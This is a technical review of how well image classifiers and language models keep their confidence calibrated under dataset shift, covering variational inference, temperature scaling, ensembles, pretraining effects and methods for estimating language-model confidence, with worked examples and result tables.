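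### Why variational inference won on MNIST but did not scale

On ordinary MNIST digits, variational inference was the least accurate method, but under strong rotation or translation it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It was the least confident method overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of the other methods. Reviewers of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues asked why it did so well on this dataset and not on the rest, and later research suggests two partial answers.

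First, the method can be underconfident on familiar data. The usual mean-field version treats every weight as independent of the others. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression, this assumption makes predictions too uncertain, on average, for inputs like the training data.

Take a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and suppose the inputs were always equal in training. The data then fix the sum of the weights closely but give no information about their difference. Mean-field inference cannot represent this, because it cannot link a higher value of one weight to a lower value of the other. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and let the data be 99 times as informative as the prior about either weight when the other is known. The variances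 of the prediction, for new inputs of length 1, are:

| New inputs | Correct variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in training | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Equal in size, opposite in sign | 1 | 0.01 |

The mean-field variance is twice the correct variance for familiar inputs and a hundredth of it for unfamiliar ones. If the same happens in classification, a network that is underconfident on upright digits can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident, which would help under mild rotation. Under strong shift, the theory predicts that the network will have too little uncertainty, so it cannot explain the whole MNIST result.

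The choice of shifts may be the other part of the answer. One reviewer in 2019 expected exact Bayesian inference not to degrade under shift, and attributed the degradation to the approximations. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested Bayesian networks with a slow sampling method that comes much closer to exact inference. The Bayesian network was more accurate than a single ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

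Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to inputs that never varied in training. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the weights attached to them don't affect the training predictions, and Bayesian inference leaves them as random draws from the prior. If fog brightens the corners, the network multiplies the new values by random weights. Ordinary training shrinks the same weights towards zero, so the network ignores those pixels. In their MNIST tests, Bayesian networks were most competitive when the digits had been rotated, translated, sheared or rescaled. The 2019 test used only rotation and translation, which may have favoured Bayesian methods. This evidence is indirect because Izmailov and colleagues compared accuracy and did not use variational inference for these tests.

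Larger networks were hard to train with variational inference. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* that learning a mean and a spread for each weight doubles the number of values to learn, and that drawing random weights at every step makes the training signal noisier. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied variational inference to only one layer in each branch of the network, removed a standard normalisation step and changed the activation function. They did not report the full method on ImageNet or the newsgroup messages. On Criteo, the full method had a Brier score of 0.512 at every quartile, about what a model would score if it gave every ad almost no chance of a click.

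*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that as certain networks get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field solution approach those of the prior. The theorem requires activation functions with a symmetry about zero that the ReLU lacks, so it does not directly cover most of the networks in the benchmark.

Developers often worked around such problems by weakening the method. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a prominent public codebase that reduced the penalty for leaving the prior to between 0.5% and 45% of its full value, and kept moving the prior's mean to match the current solution. The result is no longer close to the Bayesian average that motivates the method.

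Shen and colleagues have since shown that a better optimiser removes much of the difficulty of training with variational inference. Their optimiser trained a 50-layer image network on ImageNet with nearly the same amount of computation as AdamW, a standard optimiser, and reached an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.066 for AdamW. They tested it on ordinary test photographs, so the result shows that variational inference can scale but not that it stays calibrated under shift.

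### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all the shifts in the benchmark either made the inputs less informative, for example by blurring images or replacing category values with random ones, or presented cases with no right answer. Lower confidence is the right response to both kinds of shift, so the benchmark favours methods that become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It did not test changes in how common the classes are, or concept shift that leaves the inputs looking familiar. If fraudsters start making payments that resemble ordinary grocery shopping, ten networks trained on last year's data may all classify those payments as genuine.

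The medians also weight every corruption and intensity equally. A camera with a dirty lens may produce images with only one of the 16 corruptions, and the methods could rank differently on that one than they do overall.

The models were typical of 2019. The photograph classifiers had 20 or 50 layers, and the text classifier was a single recurrent layer of 32 units. Newer image models can start out underconfident, so a correction may need to raise their confidence rather than lower it. Gillis and Trappenberg have since reported that the ensemble's advantage over other methods narrows once developers calibrate its members individually.

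The models and their temperatures stayed fixed during the test, and no labels arrived. This resembles a deployed system in the first days or months after a shift, before any outcomes from the new data are known. Once outcomes arrive, developers can refit the temperature or retrain the model, and a method that takes less compute but is updated often might then do better than an ensemble that is never updated. The benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

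## Newer image models and the remedies tested on them

The photograph classifiers in the 2019 benchmark were convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that slide across it. By 2021 developers also had designs such as the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) studied how calibration relates to accuracy in the leading image classifiers of the time. They found that the newest models, especially those without convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, and kept this advantage under shift.

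Guo and colleagues had found that the networks of 2017 were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, which suggested that calibration got worse as accuracy improved. The 2021 results were therefore a surprise, and raised the hope that better models might be well calibrated without any special remedy. Later tests on newer models and other kinds of image have only partly supported this.

### Current models can be underconfident

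Hekler and colleagues tested six models, each from a different family. They class ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA as current, and ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer as traditional. They ran all six on ImageNet and on 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of these apply 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two are ImageNet-V2, which contains 10,000 new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 tends to misclassify them.

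On ordinary ImageNet, the current models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. The current models were underconfident, so ConvNeXt's average confidence was roughly nine percentage points below its accuracy.

Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so this underconfidence gave the current models some protection. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the traditional models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Under synthetic corruption, the current models' ECE also fell as severity increased. ImageNet-A shows a similar divide, but that comparison is biased against ResNet because the dataset's photographs were chosen to make it fail.

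On ordinary ImageNet, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. But it also made the current models' calibration worse under some shifts. At the two highest corruption severities, it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also increased it. EVA's calibration got worse even on ImageNet-V2, while ConvNeXt's improved there and got worse only on the harder ImageNet-A. Still, the recalibrated current models had a lower ECE under severe shift than the recalibrated traditional ones.

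The study tested only six models, so it cannot show why the current ones were underconfident. All three current models had been pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, whereas ResNet and Swin had been trained on only the standard 1,000. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as possible causes, and leave separating them to later work.

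### Medical images reverse the ranking

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the models, which means they continued training them on new tasks, using breast ultrasounds, children's chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, so a hospital that chose a transformer because of the 2021 results would have ended up with a worse model.

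The protection against shift also disappeared. Hekler and colleagues tested this only on the skin images, using 15 kinds of corruption. ECE rose along with classification errors in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. It rose least in BEiT but remained lowest in ConvNeXt.

Since the architectures had not changed, Hekler and colleagues conclude that the resilience on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. This is plausible, but fine-tuning may also have removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the shift.

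Flexible calibration methods that fit a whole curve had beaten temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical tasks. The breast dataset has only 780 images in total, which leaves few for fitting a curve.

### Training networks to be less confident

Synthetic corruptions such as pixel noise are convenient for testing, but hospitals are more likely to encounter images from a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. The medical shifts included mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides stained at other hospitals, and retinal photographs from other countries, some taken with phone cameras. The other tasks included wildlife photographs from new locations and drawings of objects that the models had learned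 from photographs.

One group of remedies changes the training itself. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which gives the true class a probability of 1, with

smoothed target = (1 − λ) · original target + λ / C

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the value used in the study, the true class gets 0.955 and every other class 0.005. The network then gains nothing by pushing its confidence all the way to 100%. Entropy regularisation works on the predictions instead. It subtracts a multiple of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, from the training loss, so the network is penalised less for predictions that leave some doubt.

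Without post-hoc correction, using both techniques together gave the best calibration under shift, and did so more consistently than either technique alone. The combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

The special training losses lost their advantage once Roschewitz and colleagues calibrated the models after training, and none consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Developers who plan to recalibrate therefore have little reason to change how they train.

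### Calibrating with unrelated images

The most effective remedy for a single model was to add irrelevant photographs to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues used images of textures, which belonged to none of the classes in any task, and gave each a target that split the probability equally among the classes. They then fitted the temperature as usual on the combined set.

Suppose a two-class model gives 100 calibration images a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 90 of them. It is already calibrated, so ordinary temperature scaling leaves it alone. Now add ten texture images, to which the model also gives a confidence of 0.90 but whose target is 0.50. The confidence that best fits all 110 is

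(100 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50) / 110 = 0.864

which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.19. If a shift then lowers accuracy to 80% without changing the scores, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.064 instead of 0.10.

Across all eight tasks, calibrators fitted with texture images were the best under shift. Textures helped with X-rays as well as with ordinary photographs, so the images did not need to resemble those in the task. A set about 10% as large as the ordinary calibration set was a good compromise for most tasks and methods.

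Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that sets a separate temperature for each image and was designed to use unrelated images. Simple temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same unrelated images. After accounting for these extra images, the researchers found no significant differences between the calibrators, so the gain came from the data, not the algorithm.

The same change makes calibration worse on familiar images. In the example, the model is right on 90% of them but its confidence is now 0.864, so its calibration error has risen from zero to 0.036, exactly as much as the error under shift has fallen. The change therefore lowers the average calibration error across all cases only if more than half of them come from the shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off on several real tasks, where the calibrators that did best under shift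 sometimes had a much higher ECE on in-distribution data.

### Why the advice changes for ensembles

Ensembles were again better calibrated under shift than their individual members. Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three models picked at random from those already trained for the task. Contrary to the earlier advice, adding unrelated images often worsened the ensembles' calibration under shift, notably on the retinal, mammogram and tissue tasks, and did even more harm on in-distribution data.

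Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than applying it to the averaged predictions, but the reverse order gave a lower ECE on in-distribution data for five of the eight tasks.

Averaging may explain both results. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If three calibrated members are each right 85% of the time, the ensemble might be right 88% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. This underconfidence is an error on familiar data, but it helps offset overconfidence under shift, much as ConvNeXt's does. Calibrating the ensemble afterwards removes the underconfidence, while adding unrelated images to the members' calibration data increases it, possibly too much.

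Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data for reuse in many tasks. Whichever calibrator they used, the resulting classifiers were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. After a further test, they attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than model size. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member.

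### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining has not been enough in every field. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for another model to use. Half had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the rest on general photographs. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of each to classify satellite images. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per dataset, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

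The results below are averages over four classification datasets. Cloud severity runs from 1 to 5.

| Pretraining | Accuracy, clear | ECE, clear | ECE, cloud severity 3 | Same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General photographs | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

On clear images the two groups were almost identical. Under cloud, both became badly overconfident, but the satellite encoders did worse, and they also had the higher average ECE under every other combination of corruption and severity. Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clear images would not have helped. Lehmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the ranking on clear images and the ranking at cloud severity 3, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

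The satellite encoders seem to respond too little to damaged images. Corruption changed the arrangement of images in their output less than it did for the general encoders, although it destroyed just as much of the information needed for the task. The linear layer's input therefore gave little indication of the damage. Wrong predictions made with over 90% confidence on strongly displaced images were 14% of the total for satellite encoders and 6% for general ones.

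This evidence is only correlational. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, also changed little under corruption but produced the fewest such errors. The groups also differed in architecture and size, and training on general photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, which may have prepared those encoders for the test. Still, the results count against a simple reading of Hekler and colleagues' explanation, since pretraining on similar images did not protect the encoders here.

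Ensembles helped less than in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, averaging five classifiers lowered ECE by 0.026 at cloud severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These ensembles were much weaker because all five classifiers were linear layers on the same encoder, much like the last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that produces a range of plausible functions instead of one. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

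### Protecting in-distribution calibration during training

Some recent methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, start from the idea that networks often rely on fine visual detail that a shift can easily change. During training, they remove fine detail from a random share of the images, much as JPEG compression does, so the network learns to use broader shapes. On its own, this makes the network underconfident on ordinary images.

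They therefore check each training step for a conflict. Let g be the gradient of the main training loss and c the gradient of a calibration loss, which they compute on the unfiltered images. Training moves the network's weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. If g · c is negative, the step would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images, so they replace g with

g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) · c

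If g = (3, −1) and c = (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so the two conflict and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The step keeps only the part of g that does not harm calibration.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows what each part contributes.

| Method | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| Gradient correction only | 0.022 | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.007 | 0.068 |

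Here the combination was better on both kinds of image, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Some of it remained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The full method's ECE there was much lower than that of filtering alone on ordinary images (0.028 against 0.117) but slightly higher on corrupted images (0.105 against 0.097).

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results because it covers only small steps and calibration on the training images, which a network may classify almost perfectly. The advantage over simpler methods varies. On tissue slides from a new hospital, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.122 for ordinary training and 0.026 for mixup. Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels, did slightly better on a corrupted subset of ImageNet.

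Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds was best calibrated after about 60. Further training made it slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Their method saves the early version and penalises the final model for departing from the early version's predictions and from the class structure in its features. This lowered ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 0.034 to 0.005. On corrupted images, the method had lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity.

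### Adjusting confidence by distance from the training data

Instead of fitting one temperature for all inputs, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, reduce the model's influence as an input gets further from the training data:

final prediction = w(x) · model's prediction + (1 − w(x)) · fallback prediction

The weight w(x) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the distance grows. For classification, the method blends the raw scores rather than the probabilities. The developer chooses the fallback, which by default reflects the average and spread of the model's outputs on the training data.

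They learn the weight from ordinary validation data, which always includes some images that are more unusual than others. In tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, calibration improved under shift, and results on in-distribution data were competitive.

Such a method depends on how well distance predicts error. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an earlier method that raises the temperature for images far from the training data. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides with some calibrators, and had little effect on many other tasks.

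### Where the studies agree and why they differ

In these studies, good calibration on in-distribution data does not reliably predict calibration under severe shift. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data is also an unreliable defence, though the studies differ on whether it helps, does nothing or causes harm. Results from Zhang and colleagues and from Lehmann and colleagues show how widely the findings vary.

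| Training and shifted test data | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| Ordinary training, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| Satellite encoders, cloud severity 3 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Label smoothing, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| Ordinary training, corrupted Tiny-ImageNet | 0.258 | 0.362 |

Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in how the models were calibrated on clean data. If a model is overconfident on clean data, the fitted temperature lowers its confidence everywhere, which also helps under shift. The satellite classifiers were nearly calibrated on clear images, so there was little to correct. EVA was underconfident, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, which made its calibration worse on degraded images.

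The result on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, seems to fit the same pattern as EVA's. The network's accuracy on the corrupted images was only 24%, so underconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE above 0.24. Temperature scaling almost certainly made an overconfident model more confident.

Developers can check for this danger before release because they know the fitted temperature by then. A value below 1 improves calibration on familiar data by removing protection against shift. Mattei and Loureiro recommend keeping the temperature at 1 or above for a different reason. Doing so would have avoided the damage to EVA but left it underconfident on ordinary images.

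The kind of shift explains other conflicting results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.235 to 0.110. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where the shift came from a different laboratory's stain, it raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.170 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 71%.

The choice of measure seems to matter less, but it can still affect the conclusions. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins in the ECE could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. Hekler and colleagues found current models worse calibrated on ordinary images, and binning is unlikely to explain this, because the pattern held when they repeated their analysis with 25 and 50 bins instead of 15. In the satellite study, temperature scaling already worsened ECE at cloud severity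 4 but still improved the average log-probability of the true class at severity 5. Log-probability penalises confident mistakes heavily, so slightly lowering the most extreme confidences can improve it even while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows.

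## Language models and agents: confidence on unfamiliar tasks

The image classifiers in the tests above chose from a fixed list of classes. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write any text in reply, so researchers testing its calibration must first choose a number to treat as its confidence and decide what counts as a correct answer. Researchers also knew the classifiers' training data, but few people outside the company that built a language model know what it was trained on.

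### Ways to get a confidence from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer | question) = Πₜ p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Multiplying ten token probabilities of 0.95 gives 0.60, so long answers score low whether or not they are right. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the probability of a T-token answer, which here gives 0.95. Both numbers apply to one particular wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" have separate probabilities even though they are the same answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Researchers can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and read off the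 probability of the token "true", a method known as P(True).

Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. It can be measured even in commercial models that hide their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the generated text, so stated confidence is closer to what they rely on. But it depends on the wording of the prompt, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that it varies between answers that mean the same thing.

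Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence from how often its answers to the same question agree, without asking the model how confident it is. If seven of ten answers match, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. Numerical answers are easy to match, but free-text answers require a second model to judge whether they mean the same thing. Because agreement measures only consistency, a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

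Developers can train a separate predictor to estimate the chance of success from the language model's internal activity or from a record of its actions. Training the predictor requires past cases with known outcomes, or with a substitute for those outcomes, such as agreement.

"Correct" can mean the right letter, the right number, text that another model judges equivalent to a reference answer, or code that passes its tests. What the confidence refers to also depends on when the model gives it, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) stress in *CALIBER*. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before starting should be 0.6. After an attempt, its confidence should reflect whether that attempt succeeded.

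An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, and what usually matters is whether the whole run succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that one failed step often ruins the run. If each of 20 steps has an independent 97% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 54%, so confidence that is calibrated for single steps is a poor guide to the outcome of the run.

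### When is a task unfamiliar?

Developers mostly do not disclose the text they train language models on, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a given test question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that the answers to popular question sets are likely to have been in the training data. To avoid this, researchers can write new questions and keep them private, but a new question can still closely resemble older text.

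Most researchers therefore measure shift from a smaller dataset that they control. For example, they calibrate or fine-tune a model on mathematics and then test it on general knowledge. The model may already have been trained on text about both subjects, so these experiments test whether the correction transfers to a new task, but they cannot show how a model behaves on material absent from all its training data.

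### Post-training and overconfidence

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that post-training made the model's calibration worse. Most later reports omit calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for them in the public documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

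Outside researchers can compare a model before and after post-training only if the developer releases both versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes this comparison for six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Adding the usual chat format, which marks who wrote each message, raised it to 0.22. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse calibration. ECE rose much less in the largest Llama model (from 0.06 to 0.11) than in the smallest Gemma model (from 0.06 to 0.42).

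Part of the problem is that these models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's previous message or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Presenting an answer as the user's suggestion before asking for confidence therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, although it made little difference to the largest Llama model's stated confidence.

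Two studies found that post-training can damage calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after instruction training, regardless of the dataset used, and finds that label smoothing reduces it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that even small base models are usually calibrated over the meanings of their answers. Letting base models reason step by step broke this calibration on mathematics, making them underconfident rather than overconfident.

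The way developers reward answers may explain much of the overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers but not calibration. The larger model's calibration worsened more on an unfamiliar task than on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, its ECE rose from 0.25 to 0.40 even though its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. On mathematics, ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.16.

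### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before testing 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two Llama 3.1 models. The questions covered true-or-false trivia, school science, reading comprehension, logic problems from a law school entrance exam, detecting false answers, and life expectancy.

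The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the direction of the error varied by task. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where they were right 59% of the time, and when judging answers, about half of which were false. On school science and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. The logic result rests on 86 of the original 230 questions because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

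The life expectancy test varies the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. A model predicts a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability. For predictions within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose too little as the questions got easier, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

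Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Their guesses were only slightly better, so the improvement came almost entirely from more accurate confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and a true probability of 53%.

Newer models vary just as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some from 2026, on 200 private questions. The questions involved physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse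 than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, with 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is no longer universal among post-trained models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the judgments of newer commercial models match their stated confidence more consistently, but this consistency doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

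Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the two about equally well calibrated in three models, with stated confidence often slightly better. For all six post-trained models in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages had a higher (worse) ECE than P(True). Michael and colleagues scored only the model's top option, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option separately, so a model that gave the three wrong answers too much confidence scored badly.

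### Telling difficulty from shift

A higher calibration error on a new task does not show that the change of subject caused it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, then

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q²

A model that gives every answer a confidence of q = 0.9 has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.13 on a test where it is right 85% of the time. On a test where it is right 50% of the time, its ECE is 0.40 and its Brier score is 0.41. The larger error matters because it would mislead someone relying on the model's confidence, but a harder test in the original subject would have produced it too.

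Yang and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between real models, where differences in accuracy and differences in ECE correlated at −0.67. They propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or weighting right and wrong answers so that both models have the same accuracy. Under these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse calibrated.

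Weighting answers to a set accuracy can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but weighting its answers to an accuracy of 60% gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. The adjusted figure shows how confident the model is when right and when wrong, but no longer shows whether its probabilities are accurate in use. Keeping the test questions the same and changing only the data used for calibration isolates shift more cleanly.

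### Agreement across languages and subjects

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a model's confidence without correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the researchers record only whether the two answers match. They then group questions with similar confidence scores. If the second answer matched the first in 70% of the cases with scores near 0.9, the method lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.7. After calibration, the model needs to answer each question only once.

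The scores can be token probabilities or the output of a small predictor trained to predict agreement from the model's internal activity. The method is calibrated for correctness only to the extent that agreement tracks correctness.

Zollo and colleagues first tested transfer between groups of languages, using mathematics problems in eight languages. ECE was 0.08 with the learned predictor and 0.14 with raw token probabilities. They also moved calibrators between two mathematics datasets and among three sets of factual questions. They used every dataset for both calibration and testing, so average difficulty was about the same with and without shift.

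| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Facts, same dataset | Facts, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned predictor corrected by agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| 100 answers to each test question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

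Raw token probabilities use no calibration data, and their ECE hardly changed, which confirms that the test questions were comparable. The increases in the two middle rows are therefore mostly due to shift. On mathematics, the learned predictor lost nearly all its advantage, and corrected token probabilities became less well calibrated than raw ones. On factual questions, both methods kept much of their benefit.

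Asking each new question 100 times avoids the transfer problem because the confidence estimate comes from the model's answers to that question. This takes far more computation, and the estimates are still imperfect on factual questions, with an ECE of 0.14, because a model that repeats a mistake gives answers that agree but are wrong.

### Trained on mathematics, tested on facts

CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before any reasoning and once after the answer. Training compares the first figure with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. In both cases the reward falls as the squared difference grows. Training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers.

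The tests then used GPQA and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives results for the second confidence. Its last column gives the Brier score, a(1 − a), that a model with accuracy a on that test would get if it always reported a as its confidence.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
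| 7B, mathematics | 0.780 | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.382 | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.817 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
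| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Training improved calibration on every test, including those far from mathematics. Much of this gain came from rewarding calibration at all, since an existing method that trains a single confidence after the answer cut the 7B model's ECE on GPQA to 0.149. Matching each confidence to the right target also helped. ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar tests for both models when Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets.

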